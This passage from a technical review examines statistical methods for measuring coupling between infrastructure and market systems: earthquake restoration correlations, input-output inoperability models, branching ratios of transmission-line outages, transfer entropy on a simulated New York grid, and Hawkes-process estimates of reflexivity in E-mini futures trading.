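| 3 | 70% | 60% | 10 | 30 |
| 4 | 90% | 70% | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 90% | 5 | 20 |
| 6 | 100% | 95% | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 5 |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The two restoration curves have a correlation of 0.96 at zero lag, mostly because both trend upward. If a telephone company reconnected a steady 10 per cent of its customers every day, regardless of the electricity supply, its curve would still have a correlation of 0.90 with the same power curve.

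The analyst therefore has to remove the trend first, for instance by replacing each day's level with its gain over the previous day. In the example, the gains in each column average 10 points, and their squared deviations from that average add up to 750. With no lag, the products of the deviations add up to 125, so the correlation is 125/750, or 0.17. When the analyst compares each day's power gain with the next day's phone gain, the products add up to 650 and the correlation is 0.87. The correlation therefore peaks at a lag of one day, which is the delay built into the figures.

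An index has to account for both that peak and its lag. One illustrative rule divides the peak by 1 + √|*h*|, which leaves it unchanged at a lag of zero and halves it at a lag of one day. The invented services would score 0.43. Any such rule is arbitrary because the data don't determine how many days of delay should offset a given amount of correlation.

### Values for the Bío-Bío region

*Lifeline System Interdependencies* (Dueñas-Osorio, 2012), a presentation to San Francisco's Lifelines Council, lists peaks and lags for Chile's Bío-Bío Region (Region VIII) and two of its cities, Concepción and Talcahuano. It does not state the unit of the lags or define their sign. Days are the plausible unit, because repairs went on for weeks. The directions in the table assume that water came back last, as it did in the records from individual sites. The last column applies the illustrative rule above.

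| Pair of services | Peak | Lag | Peak ÷ (1 + √lag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and mobile phones, region | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Power and fixed phones, region | 0.84 | phones 2 later | 0.35 |
| Power and mobile phones, region | 0.73 | phones 2 later | 0.30 |
| Power and water, Talcahuano | 0.75 | water 8 later | 0.20 |
| Power and water, Concepción | 0.35 | water 8 later | 0.09 |
| Regional fixed phones and Talcahuano water | 0.96 | water 11 later | 0.22 |

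The highest peak in the presentation, 0.96, is for an unlikely pair, telephones across the region and water in one city. But Dueñas-Osorio and Kwasinski report that fixed and mobile phones had the strongest coupling within each region, followed by couplings within and between telecommunications and power in adjacent regions. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how an index penalises delay.

Strengths also differed between neighbouring cities. The peak correlation between power and water was more than twice as high in Talcahuano as in Concepción. This does not necessarily mean that Talcahuano's waterworks relied more on the grid, because Concepción's electricity correlates better with Talcahuano's water (0.53) than with Concepción's own (0.35). A pumping station or treatment plant that served both cities might explain this, but so might chance. In a 30-day record, the daily gains of two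 unrelated services would have a correlation beyond ±0.36 at any given lag about one time in 20, and searching many lags for the highest value makes a spurious peak more likely.

The lags are not entirely consistent either. Power in Concepción and regional power match best with no lag, yet water in Concepción follows the city's power by 8 and the region's by 13. If the lag measured a physical delay, such as the time to refill a reservoir, the two figures should be about the same.

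### Comparing sites instead of days

A regional curve doesn't show where repairs took place. Wu, Dueñas-Osorio and Villagrán (2012), in *Spatial Quantification of Lifeline System Interdependencies*, therefore used the number of days until full restoration at 94 sites in the Talcahuano–Concepción area. Power took between 1 and 61 days to return, and water between 3 and 75. The correlation is high if the sites where power took longest to return were also those where water took longest. They obtained 0.483 for power and water at the same site, which they considered reasonable compared with the four values between 0.35 and 0.75 from the time series.

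In *Uncovering the Heterogeneity of Spatial Lifeline System Interdependencies*, Paredes-Toro, Dueñas-Osorio and Cimellaro (2014) extended this to four services, with 94 sites for power and water and 70 for telephone and internet. To compare places a short distance apart, they estimated restoration times at points between the sites by kriging, which takes weighted averages of nearby measurements. They then calculated correlations at increasing distances around each site.

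| Pair | Correlation at the same place |
|---|---|
| Telephone and internet | 0.969 |
| Power and telephone | 0.554 |
| Water and telephone | 0.504 |
| Power and internet | 0.502 |
| Power and water | 0.494 |
| Water and internet | 0.471 |

The correlation between telephone and internet stands out, probably because of a common cause: both services used equipment in the same central offices. The other five values are too close together to rank. The 95 per cent range for power and water would run from about 0.32 to 0.63 even if the 94 sites were independent, and neighbouring sites are not. A later earthquake in the same area would have to produce a very different correlation before anyone could conclude that the coupling had changed.

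Paredes-Toro and colleagues also estimate that coupling reaches about 1.5 kilometres and that power and water were more closely coupled towards the east than in other directions. The distance is somewhat doubtful because sites in the data of Wu and colleagues are on average about 1.2 kilometres from their nearest neighbour, so patterns at shorter distances come largely from interpolation. Wu and colleagues warn that a mesh finer than the data can create false correlations close to a site. They used a mesh with 500-metre steps, while the 2014 study used 125-metre steps. The 2014 study attributes a sudden drop in the correlation between telephone and internet after about 200 metres to the range of wireless equipment, but 70 sites spread over a metropolitan area can hardly resolve such a distance.

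### The same pattern in Japan

The magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake of March 2011 allowed a comparison between Chile and Japan. Krishnamurthy, Kwasinski and Dueñas-Osorio (2016), in *Comparison of Power and Telecommunications Dependencies and Interdependencies*, used two related measures. Dependence predominance indicates which service's recovery leads the other's, and a restoration delay index describes the timing.

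In both countries, the return of power led the return of mobile service more strongly than the return of landline service. A real dependency could produce this difference if landline exchanges had better backup power than mobile towers. Landline and mobile service tended to recover together in both countries, which the three researchers attribute to shared switching centres and transmission links.

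Paredes-Toro and colleagues mention Cimellaro, Solari and Bruneau (2014) among those who applied the time-series method to other earthquakes. *Physical infrastructure interdependency and regional resilience index*, the 2014 study of Tohoku, extends the measure from pairs of services to a score for a whole region, so any error in the coupling strengths carries over into the regional score. Cimellaro and Solari wrote a separate article on the best period over which to calculate the weights in such an index, so choosing the estimation window is a problem even within a single recovery.

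Finding the same pattern in Chile in 2010 and Japan in 2011 makes a coincidence less likely. The two cases do not establish a change over time, because the countries had different equipment, damage and repair organisations. If the coupling between power and mobile phones had been stronger in Japan, any of these differences would have been a more likely explanation than the year.

### Correlation without dependence

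Two recoveries can still share other influences after the trend is removed from their curves. Suppose a single crew in the invented example repaired the electricity cable in each street on one day and the telephone line on the next. The table would contain the same figures, with the same peak of 0.87 at a lag of one day, even if the telephones needed no electricity. Transfer entropy, a measure of how much one series' past helps to predict another, would also suggest that power influences telephones, because the crew's timetable makes power restoration a good predictor of telephone restoration.

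The Chilean sites show signs of such shared influences, as service tended to return earlier in the south of the area than in the north. Wu and colleagues suggest that crews worked from south to north or that the north was more heavily damaged. Either would delay both power and water at northern sites. If location accounted for half of the variation in each service's repair times and the rest was independent, the correlation between the two services' repair times would be 0.5, almost exactly the published value for power and water.

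Some dependence certainly existed. Dueñas-Osorio lists roads, telecommunications and logistics among the things that delayed restoration, and private communication links and mobile generators among the remedies. Those generators could provide a better test of dependence than the curves do. If telephone exchanges with a generator came back before grid power returned, while similar exchanges nearby without one waited for the grid, it would be hard to explain the difference by the shaking or the repair crews.

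Another problem with the lag is that services can fail and recover at different speeds. In Talcahuano, water returned about eight days after power, but Paredes-Toro and colleagues found some of the longest water delays where liquefaction, the loss of firmness in wet soil during shaking, had damaged the ground. Crews had to repair pipes there regardless of when power returned. The eight days may therefore mostly reflect the time needed for pipe repairs rather than how quickly a blackout stops the water.

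### Fitting several recoveries at once

Monsalve and de la Llera (2019), in *Data-driven estimation of interdependencies and restoration of infrastructure systems*, replaced pairwise correlation with a statistical model in which the systems recover as interdependent processes. They fitted and tested the model on restoration curves from six earthquakes, using a calibration algorithm written for the purpose.

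A joint model can separate a system's own pace of recovery from the effect of other systems on it. For example, the rate at which telephone service returns could depend on both the number of broken lines and how much of the grid is working. The telephone company that recovers at a steady 10 per cent a day would then get a coupling near zero, since its progress does not speed up when power returns. Unlike a correlation coefficient, a joint model can also predict the course of a recovery, so researchers can check it against an earthquake left out of the fitting.

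But a good prediction would still not prove that one service depends on another. If crews in most countries repair power before telephones, a model that treats this habit as a technical need will predict the next recovery quite well. Distinguishing habit from technical need would require data on crews, damage or backup supplies as well as the restoration curves.

Fitting one set of coupling strengths to all six earthquakes gives more data per estimate but assumes that the strengths do not differ between events. Fitting a separate set to each earthquake would remove that assumption but leave only one recovery to support each set. Monsalve and de la Llera conclude that their model can estimate a system's restoration and resilience after a mainshock, which is a more modest claim than tracking how its coupling changes over the years.

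### Coupling from economic tables

The dynamic inoperability input-output model starts from the opposite end. It takes the strengths of the dependencies as given and calculates the recovery curves. Inoperability, *x*, is the share of a system's planned output that it fails to deliver, from 0 for normal service to 1 for none. In each time step it changes according to

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) + *K*[*A* *x*(*t*) + *c*(*t*) − *x*(*t*)].

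*A* is a table of coefficients in which *a*ᵢⱼ is the inoperability that a complete failure of system *j* causes in system *i*. The term *c* is the direct damage from outside, and *K* contains each system's recovery rate. In the economic form of the model, the coefficients come from input-output tables, which record what industries buy from one another. These coefficients are easy to obtain for a whole country, but the size of a payment is a poor guide to technical need. For example, a water utility may spend very little on a data link that it needs to run its pumps.

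The recovery rate is calculated from the time a system usually takes to recover. Clavijo Mesa and colleagues give an example with two infrastructures that take 14 and 21 days. Dividing the natural logarithm of 100 by these times gives rates of 0.33 and 0.22 per day. At these rates, inoperability falls to roughly 1 per cent by the end of each recovery period.

In the equation, *K* multiplies the whole bracket, so the same rate sets how fast a system recovers and how fast it loses output when another system fails. In the example, if infrastructure 2 fails completely and stays down, infrastructure 1 loses 20 per cent of its output after one day, 33 per cent after two, 42 per cent after three and eventually 60 per cent. This gradual loss is clearly wrong for a pump without a battery. The model has no separate term for the delay between cause and effect, although that delay is one of the two parts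 of coupling.

An analyst can update the economic coefficients only when a statistics office publishes a new table. Because these tables usually add up a year's transactions, they cannot show a change that lasts a week. Clavijo Mesa and colleagues note that the standard model keeps the coefficients fixed throughout a disruption, although some researchers have used expert judgement to increase them as an outage continues.

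Their own multi-state version, published in 2025, replaces each fixed coefficient with several, one for each range of inoperability in the supplying system. They estimate these coefficients by simulation on detailed networks instead of taking them from economic tables. A program knocks out random parts of a test power grid with 57 nodes, works out which parts of an 85-node water network lose their supply, and repeats this 1,000 times. The fixed model has a coefficient of 0.93 for water's dependence on power. In the multi-state version, the coefficient is still 0.93 when the grid has lost 80 per cent of its output. When the grid has lost 50 per cent, it falls to 0.37, which lowers the estimated loss of water from 47 to 19 per cent.

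That last figure looks too low. The 0.37 is already the average water loss in simulated runs with a power loss of that size, calculated from the upper end of each range. Clavijo Mesa and colleagues then multiply it by the 50 per cent power loss, which appears to count the severity of the blackout twice. Without this step, the water loss would be up to 37 per cent, much closer to the fixed model's result.

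The general idea still holds despite this objection, since a small blackout should affect a water network with some spare capacity disproportionately less than a large one. But the coefficient changes during a disruption only by moving along a fixed curve. A blackout of the same size five years later would give the same coefficient, 0.37, unless someone had revised the description of the networks. Recalculating it after a revision is easy, since each set of 1,000 runs took about 90 seconds on an ordinary processor. When Clavijo Mesa and colleagues gave the water treatment plant a backup generator in the model, the initial water loss in a severe blackout fell from 75 to 45 per cent. An operator could repeat the calculation every evening if someone recorded that day's changes to generators, connections and capacities. The test networks were artificial, and the layout of the water network came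 from an electrical test system, so the published coefficients do not describe a real city.

### The years between earthquakes

Restoration curves are useful because they come from real failures, but large failures are rare. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE, 2019) presents restoration curves for electricity, water and gas after the earthquakes in Kobe (1995), off Tohoku (2011) and in Kumamoto (2016). Even in Japan, where earthquakes are frequent, these disasters were 16 and 5 years apart and hit different places. A city may replace most of its telephone equipment before it has a second recovery to compare with its first.

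In the meantime, the old value can serve as a check on a simulation. If a model of Talcahuano's networks as they stood in 2010 cannot reproduce that year's recovery, there is little reason to trust its coefficients for a later year. If it can, engineers can update the equipment in the model and estimate how the coupling has changed since. That estimate is calculated rather than measured, and its accuracy depends on whether the records include the changes that affect the coupling.

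Such records could easily miss the retraining of an AI controller. Suppose a water utility retrained its pump-scheduling program three times between two earthquakes. The restoration curves would reflect only the version in use during each disaster, and would combine its effects with those of the damage and the repair crews' decisions. The multi-state model could include the program, but only if an analyst tested how each version responded to a loss of power and added that response to the model.

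Smaller outages would give more frequent evidence. A storm that cuts power to one district for an afternoon produces a short restoration curve, and a utility may have dozens of these curves a year. They would be of little use for understanding a catastrophe, when crews, fuel and usable roads are all scarce at once, but they could show whether the district's telephones now fail sooner after a power cut than they did a year earlier.

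## Fourteen years of transmission line outages in North America

Transmission lines fail far more often than large earthquakes strike, and utilities routinely log every failure. *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) uses such a log to estimate how many further outages follow each one. The log comes from the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the high-voltage grid in the US Pacific Northwest, and covers 14 years from January 1999. It records each outage's starting minute, the substations at the two ends of the line and a code for the cause. The paper excludes planned outages and analyses the 10,942 automatic outages on the grid's 614 lines.

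### From outage times to a branching ratio

The method needs only the starting times. If an hour or more passes without a new outage, the next outage starts a new cascade. Within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute starts a new generation. Operators usually finish their response to an outage within an hour, and protective equipment finishes its automatic actions, such as switching a line back on, within a minute.

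Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2016) used the same log in *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, which gives an example cascade with disguised names and times. Lines went out at 15:22, 15:25, 15:27, 15:37, 15:37, 15:49 and 15:57. The two outages at 15:37 belong to the same generation, so the cascade has seven outages in six generations.

The outages in each generation are treated as the parents of those in the next. The branching ratio, λ, is the total number of child outages across all cascades divided by the total number of parent outages. Every outage counts as a parent, even if nothing follows it, and every outage after a cascade's first generation also counts as a child. The log yields 6,687 cascades, with 7,911 outages in their first generations and 3,031 in later ones, so λ is 3,031/10,942, or 0.28. Researchers estimate the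 same ratio from trades in stock index futures, where they write it as *n*.

Most of these cascades (84 per cent) stop after one generation. They still belong in the calculation, because leaving out the outages that spread no further would make the grid look more fragile than it is.

The method is easy to repeat elsewhere because many utilities already collect the data. *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation* (Ren and Dobson, 2008) had earlier estimated propagation from nine years of outages on about 200 lines. *Branching process based cascading failure probability analysis for a regional power grid* applies similar models to 14 years of outages in China.

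### What counts as a child

An outage counts as a child if it started soon after another, whatever the reason. To measure the contribution of chance alone, Dobson and colleagues kept all the outages in the log but gave them random times. λ fell to 0.08, so it would be above zero even for a grid with no coupling. In the real log, they estimate that about 6 per cent of the outages after the first in each cascade are unrelated to the earlier ones.

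In 23 per cent of the steps from one generation to the next, the child outage was on the same line, which had returned to service and then tripped again. These repeats are of little use for measuring coupling between lines. The next outage was on a neighbouring line in 17 per cent of steps and further away in the other 60 per cent. Half of all steps covered more than 100 miles. Dobson and colleagues point out that this contradicts models in which failures pass only between neighbours, as they do within each network in percolation.

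Coupling that acts within a minute does not raise λ, because it adds outages to an existing generation. About 8.4 per cent of cascades began with two outages at almost the same time. Dobson and colleagues calculate that the figure would be at most 0.2 per cent if lines failed independently. In 55 per cent of these pairs the two lines met at one substation, compared with 2 per cent of pairs drawn at random. A likely reason is that some substations disconnect two lines when a single fault occurs. A controller that tripped several lines within seconds would also enlarge the first generation without changing λ.

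### Expected outages per initial outage

If each outage leads on average to λ more, one initial outage leads to λ children, λ² grandchildren and so on. For λ below 1, the expected total, including the initial outage, is

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ).

The table applies this to the values that Dobson and colleagues report. For peak hours and summer, it gives the annual rate that would result if the condition lasted all year.

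| Cascades | Cascades a year | λ | 1/(1 − λ) | Share with more than 5 outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 478 | 0.28 | 1.39 | 2.7% |
| Not weather-related | 377 | 0.13 | 1.15 | 0.9% |
| Weather-related | 101 | 0.55 | 2.22 | 9.6% |
| Peak hours (3 pm to 8 pm) | 486 | 0.36 | 1.56 | 5% |
| Other hours | 475 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 2% |
| Summer (June to September) | 588 | 0.31 | 1.45 | 4% |
| Other months | 423 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 2% |

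For past outages, the formula holds by arithmetic. Dividing the 10,942 outages by the 7,911 initial ones gives 1.38, which matches the first row apart from rounding. Using the formula to forecast requires assuming that every outage has the same expected number of children, however far the cascade has already gone.

The assumption that λ is constant does not hold. Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, calculated λ separately for each step of the cascades in ten years of outage data. It rose from 0.18 at the first step to about 0.75 at later ones. An outage late in a cascade thus leads to an expected total of about four outages, including itself, compared with 1.4 if λ stayed at 0.28.

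The ratio may rise because each outage weakens the grid and makes the next more likely. It would also rise if λ differed between cascades, because those with a high λ would make up a growing share of the cascades that continue. The last column below shows the ratios that would result if 21 per cent of initial outages belonged to weather-related cascades with a constant λ of 0.55, and the rest to cascades with a constant λ of 0.13.

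| Generation | Outages in the 14-year log | Ratio to previous generation | Ratio from mixing two constant values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,911 | – | – |
| 2 | 1,347 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 497 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 272 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 170 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 114 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

Mixing accounts for most of the increase. The rest may come from progressive weakening or from differences between mild and severe storms. Dobson and Carreras avoid the problem by giving each of the first four steps its own ratio and using 0.75 for later steps. This version reproduces the distribution of cascade sizes well, but they tested it on the same data they had used to estimate the ratios.

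### Storm damage or stronger coupling

The way the researchers sorted the cascades exaggerates the weather's effect on coupling between lines, which appears four times as strong in bad weather. They counted a cascade as weather-related if dispatchers gave at least one of its outages a code such as wind, ice or lightning, and a long cascade has more chances to include such an outage. If dispatchers gave these codes to 15 per cent of outages at random, 15 per cent of single outages would count as weather-related, but so would 80 per cent of cascades with ten outages. λ would then be higher in the weather group even if weather had no effect.

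A bigger difficulty is that a storm can damage many lines independently within an hour. Cause codes are not enough to calculate the outage rate during storms, because they record the weather only when something fails. Dobson and colleagues therefore matched the outages by county with storm records from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The average line failed at a rate of 8.1 times a year during storms and 1.1 otherwise.

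A rough calculation shows how much this could affect λ. If a storm covered all 614 lines and each failed independently at the storm rate, a new outage would occur about every 1.8 hours. The chance of another outage within an hour of the last would be about 43 per cent, so the method would give a λ of roughly 0.4 even without any coupling. If the storm covered a quarter of the lines, the result would be closer to 0.2. Neither figure is a firm bound. The rate of 8.1 is too high for this purpose because it includes outages caused by other outages, but it also averages over mild storms, and the worst hours must have far more outages.

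Dobson and colleagues conclude that their method cannot attribute most of the increase in λ to the network, and they call for models that estimate independent and dependent outages separately. They also added random weather outages to OPA, a computer simulation of cascading blackouts, and adjusted the rate of those outages until the simulation reproduced the sizes of both kinds of cascade. Because they chose the rate to produce this match, it only weakly supports the damage explanation. They note that the weather figure may still be useful to operators, who have to deal with all the outages in an hour, whatever their cause.

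The figures for peak hours are better evidence that coupling itself changes. λ was 0.36 between 3 pm and 8 pm and 0.25 at other times, while cascades started at almost the same rate. More frequent independent failures are therefore unlikely to explain the difference, though afternoon thunderstorms could contribute by damaging several lines at about the same time. Engineers would expect λ to rise at peak times because a heavily loaded grid has less spare capacity to carry the current from a lost line.

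### How soon a change would show

The 14-year value does not show how λ changed over those years. Dobson and colleagues acknowledge that it averages over a period in which the grid evolved. An analyst could calculate λ for each year or month instead, but the sampling error would be larger.

The log contains about 782 outages a year. If the number of children follows a Poisson distribution, the standard error of λ, the typical size of its sampling error, is √(λ/*N*), where *N* is the number of outages. This gives about 0.02 for a year and 0.07 for a month with 65 outages. Two yearly values would have to differ by about 0.05, and two monthly values by about 0.18, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. An analyst would need the following amounts of data both before and after a change to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

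| Change in λ | Outages needed in each period | Length of each period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 to 0.33 | 1,900 | 2.4 years |
| 0.28 to 0.38 | 520 | 8 months |
| 0.28 to 0.48 | 150 | 10 weeks |
| 0.28 to 0.58 | 75 | 5 weeks |

These periods are too short in practice, because outages cluster more than they would under a Poisson distribution. The longest cascade that Dobson and Carreras found had 110 stages. A cascade of that length would raise λ in an otherwise ordinary month from 0.28 to about 0.7.

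Weather also varies from year to year. If the share of initial outages in weather-related cascades rose from 21 to 30 per cent, λ for the whole grid would rise by about 0.05, even if λ stayed the same both for those cascades and for the rest. A stormy year could therefore be mistaken for a change in the equipment. Comparing only cascades without weather codes would reduce this problem, but their λ of 0.13 is not far above the 0.08 that random times produce, so a good part of it may be due to coincidence.

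Changes in λ take much too long to detect for an AI controller that its operator updates every month. A month of data would have a fair chance of revealing an update's effect only if the update roughly doubled the ratio. Detecting a change of 0.05 would take 2.4 years, during which the operator would have installed 29 versions, and a yearly value would blend the effects of twelve. The operator could alternate two versions week by week and pool the outages under each, which would also balance out differences in weather. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would still take about five years, without updating either version during that time.

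λ is better suited to lasting changes, such as a new policy on how heavily operators may load the lines. It could also reveal the combined effect of moving from manual to automated control, provided that nothing else of importance changed at the same time.

### A slope index for yearly tracking

Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, proposes an index that allows for the rising ratio. It counts how many generations each cascade lasts, regardless of how many lines fail in each. In the Bonneville log, the probability that a cascade lasts exactly *k* generations closely follows

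P(*G* = *k*) = *k*^(−*s*)/ζ(*s*),

where ζ(*s*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. On a graph with logarithmic scales this is a straight line with a slope of −*s*. Dobson calls *s* the System Event Propagation Slope Index. A lower value means that long cascades are more common.

The index is 3.0 for all cascades, 2.2 during storms and 3.1 at other times. It is 2.7 during peak hours and 3.1 for the rest of the day. An index of 3.0 means that about 1 cascade in 200 lasts ten generations or more, compared with about 1 in 27 at 2.2. Independent storm damage distorts the index as well, because it relies on the same gaps of an hour and a minute.

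One very long cascade distorts the index less than it distorts λ, because the fit depends on the logarithm of the number of generations. Adding a cascade of 110 generations to a month with 40 ordinary cascades would lower the index from 3.0 to about 2.5. This change is within the monthly sampling error of about ±0.8.

Dobson gives the 95 per cent margin as roughly 5/√*n*, where *n* is the number of cascades, and recommends collecting about 1,000 cascades for a margin of ±0.16. He estimates that this would take 1.3 years, but he assumes 782 cascades a year, which is the number of outages. At 478 cascades a year, it would take about 2.1 years. A single year gives a margin of about ±0.23, so two yearly values would have to differ by about 0.3 before the change could be distinguished from chance. A change that large would occur if every hour of the year began to resemble today's peak hours, but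 a much smaller shift would go undetected.

### Several kinds of failure at once

Both λ and the slope index describe only transmission lines. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (Qi, Ju and Sun, 2017) extends the branching ratio to several types of failure. It replaces λ with a table whose entry λᵢⱼ is the average number of type *j* failures that follow directly from one type *i* failure. With power failures as one type and communication failures as another, the table would give the strength of the dependency in each direction. Qi and colleagues suggest applications of this kind, but they tested the method only on a simulated power grid with 118 nodes.

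Their simulation does not show which failure caused which, so they estimate the entries iteratively, starting with 0.5 for each. They use the current values to divide each generation's failures among the possible types of parent, recalculate the entries from that division, and repeat both steps until the values settle. The result for line outages and units of load shed (demand that the grid cuts off) is as follows.

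| One failure of this type | Line outages that follow | Units of load shed that follow |
|---|---|---|
| Line outage | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Unit of load shed | 0.0018 | 0.029 |

Line outages often lead to load shedding, but the reverse almost never happens. This makes sense, because cutting demand reduces the load on the lines.

The largest eigenvalue of such a table serves as λ, so cascades are sure to die out if it is 1 or less. Qi and colleagues estimate it as 0.55 by dividing the total number of children by the total number of parents, whatever their type. Because this is higher than the 0.45 for lines alone, they conclude that counting only one kind of failure makes the grid look safer than it is. But the largest eigenvalue calculated from the table is also about 0.45. They acknowledge the mismatch and prefer the higher figure because it does not require the numbers of children to follow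 a Poisson distribution.

That choice is questionable because the pooled ratio also depends on how cascades begin. With this table, cascades that began with line outages alone would give a pooled ratio of 0.62, even if every number of children followed a Poisson distribution. Much of the apparent extra danger could come from counting load shedding as children when it rarely causes anything further.

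The amount of data needed is a more practical obstacle. Qi and colleagues needed 1,400 simulated cascades for line outages alone and 5,500 to 6,500 for two types of failure. The Bonneville grid has 478 cascades a year, so recording that many would take 12 to 14 years. The table therefore suits simulations better than outage logs, because simulations can produce thousands of cascades for each version of a controller.

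### Transfer entropy and influential points

Branching ratios do not identify which parts of a grid have the most influence on others. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of pressure points in modern power systems using transfer entropy*, looked for grid components whose behaviour gives early warning of shortages elsewhere. Transfer entropy from X to Y measures how much the past of X improves a prediction of Y's next value, beyond what Y's own past already provides:

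TE(X → Y) = Σ *p*(*x*⁻, *y*⁺, *y*⁻) log [*p*(*y*⁺ | *y*⁻, *x*⁻) / *p*(*y*⁺ | *y*⁻)].

Here *x*⁻ and *y*⁻ are the past states of X and Y, *y*⁺ is Y's next value, and the sum covers all combinations of the three.

Suppose a transmission line is at capacity in a random half of all hours, and a town runs short of power exactly one hour after each time. The next shortage can be predicted perfectly from the line's history but not at all from the town's, so the transfer entropy from the line to the town is 1 bit. If the line instead reached capacity at six every evening, the town's history would be enough to predict every shortage, so the transfer entropy would be zero even though the line would still be causing them all.

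Tang and colleagues applied the measure to a simulated version of the grid that New York State has proposed for 2040. Combining 300 scenarios for temperature, equipment and demand with 22 years of weather gave 6,600 simulated years. For each year, they used hourly data from June to August to test whether generators, batteries and the 15 main transmission interfaces between zones helped to predict shortages at one location in zone G, which lies on the route from the upstate generators to New York City. They accepted a link if randomised versions of the data produced a link at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. With 15 interfaces, that threshold would give about 0.75 false links per simulated year even if none of the interfaces helped to predict shortages.

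The analysis often identified interfaces in the far west and centre of the state, a long way from the shortages. The selection varied between scenarios, and average temperature, sunshine, wind, water supply and battery capacity predicted it poorly. This fits the view that influence within a grid depends on its operating state as well as its layout.

In one scenario it also wrongly picked out the interface between zones G and H, probably because a lack of sunshine in zone F both reduced the flow across that interface and caused the shortages. It missed the best-known bottleneck, between zones E and G, in more than 98 per cent of simulated years. That interface was often full almost all the time, so its history contained hardly any information. Otherwise it filled up exactly when shortages occurred, so the history of the shortages already contained the same information. Tang and colleagues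 state that transfer entropy does not establish cause. A version that also takes account of the past of other components can remove the effect of a common cause, but only if the analyst has data on that cause, and the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of components.

Hourly data provide more readings than outage logs, about 2,200 for each component in a single summer. This makes transfer entropy a more plausible way to compare a controller's influence before and after retraining. The method generally assumes that each series behaves the same way statistically throughout the estimation window, so the analyst would have to calculate a separate value for each version of the controller. The weather could still cause a difference between the two values, and a controller with a great deal of influence could have a low value, as the bottleneck did.

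Establishing cause usually requires changing one component and observing what happens to the others, which is easy in a simulation. For example, one could test Tang and colleagues' suspicion about the interface between zones G and H by raising its capacity in the model, rerunning the same summer and counting the hours of shortage in zone G.

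## Automated trading in US stock index futures

The Bonneville grid has about two line outages a day, whereas the price of a busy futures contract can change more than once a second, so a change in coupling should show up much sooner in the futures records. The E-mini S&P 500 future, which tracks an index of large US companies, trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. The exchange introduced it in 1997 as a smaller version of an existing contract. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, cite estimates that high-frequency trading, in which computer programs act within fractions of a second, grew from under 10 per cent of share orders in the early 2000s to more than 60 per cent of US trading in 2009.

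They wanted to know how many price changes were responses to earlier price changes and how many to news. They used the 24,309,652 changes in the E-mini's mid-price during regular trading hours from January 1998 to August 2010. The mid-price is halfway between the highest price any buyer offers and the lowest any seller will accept. It is a better guide than the last trade price, which jumps between those two levels as buyers and sellers take turns, even when neither side has changed its offer.

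### The Hawkes process

A Hawkes process is a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Seismologists use it for earthquakes and their aftershocks. The expected number of events per second at time *t* is

*r*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *φ*(*t* − *t*ᵢ).

The background rate, *μ*, covers events that come from outside, such as reactions to news. The sum runs over all earlier events, which happened at times *t*ᵢ, and *φ* is the extra rate that each of them still contributes. The total response to one event is the area under this curve,

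*n* = ∫₀^∞ *φ*(*s*) d*s*,

which is the branching ratio, the counterpart of λ for line outages.

Filimonov and Sornette assumed an exponential decay, *φ*(*s*) = *nβ*e^(−*βs*), where 1/*β* is the average delay between an event and the events it triggers. Suppose the background rate is 0.1 events per second, *n* is 0.5 and the average delay is 5 seconds. An event immediately adds 0.1 events per second to the rate. Five seconds later it still adds 0.037, and in total it adds half an event on average. Coupling therefore has two parameters, *n* for the strength of the response and *β* for its speed.

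When *n* is below 1 and the background rate is steady, *n* is also the share of all events that earlier events triggered. An analyst estimates *n* by finding the values of *μ*, *n* and *β* that make the recorded times most probable, without having to decide which event caused which. This method should count events that fall close together by chance as background, whereas the method for line outages counts them as children.

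### A rise from 0.3 to between 0.7 and 0.8

Trading is busy in the morning, slow at lunchtime and busy again before the close, so a market's background rate changes during the day. Filimonov and Sornette therefore fitted the model to windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes, short enough to treat the rate as constant, and averaged the results over two months at a time.

| Period | Branching ratio, *n* |
|---|---|
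| Early 1998 to mid-2000 | About 0.3 |
| Mid-2000 to autumn 2002 | Rising from 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Autumn 2002 to end of 2006 | Rising from 0.6 to 0.7 |
| From early 2007 | Between 0.7 and 0.8 |

By this measure, earlier price changes triggered about 30 per cent of all price changes in 1998 and more than 70 per cent after 2007.

Growth in trading, from 16,000 contracts a day in 1998 to about 1.8 million in 2009, does not by itself explain the rise in *n*. Filimonov and Sornette kept the number of price changes on each day but gave them random times within the day, then repeated the analysis. The value of *n* from the shuffled data stayed well below the value from the real data. The number of mid-price changes also fell between 2003 and 2005 while *n* was rising. But shuffling destroys clusters of price changes whether they come from a strong response or only a fast one, so the test does not show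 which of the two had increased.

Filimonov and Sornette rejected the model in only 0.12 per cent of the 10-minute windows, but their test was lenient. The data gave times only in whole seconds, so they randomised the times within each second and rejected the model for a window only if all 50 randomised versions failed. They rejected it in 12.6 per cent of the 30-minute windows and over half of the one-hour windows.

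They attribute the rise to algorithmic and high-frequency trading, but the timing fits poorly. The ratio doubled between 2000 and 2002, when high-frequency trading was still rare by their own account. High-frequency trading then grew by about 164 per cent between 2005 and 2009, while *n* rose by at most about 0.1. Those trading figures mostly concern shares, so futures traders may have automated earlier. Slower trading programs could also have contributed to the rise.

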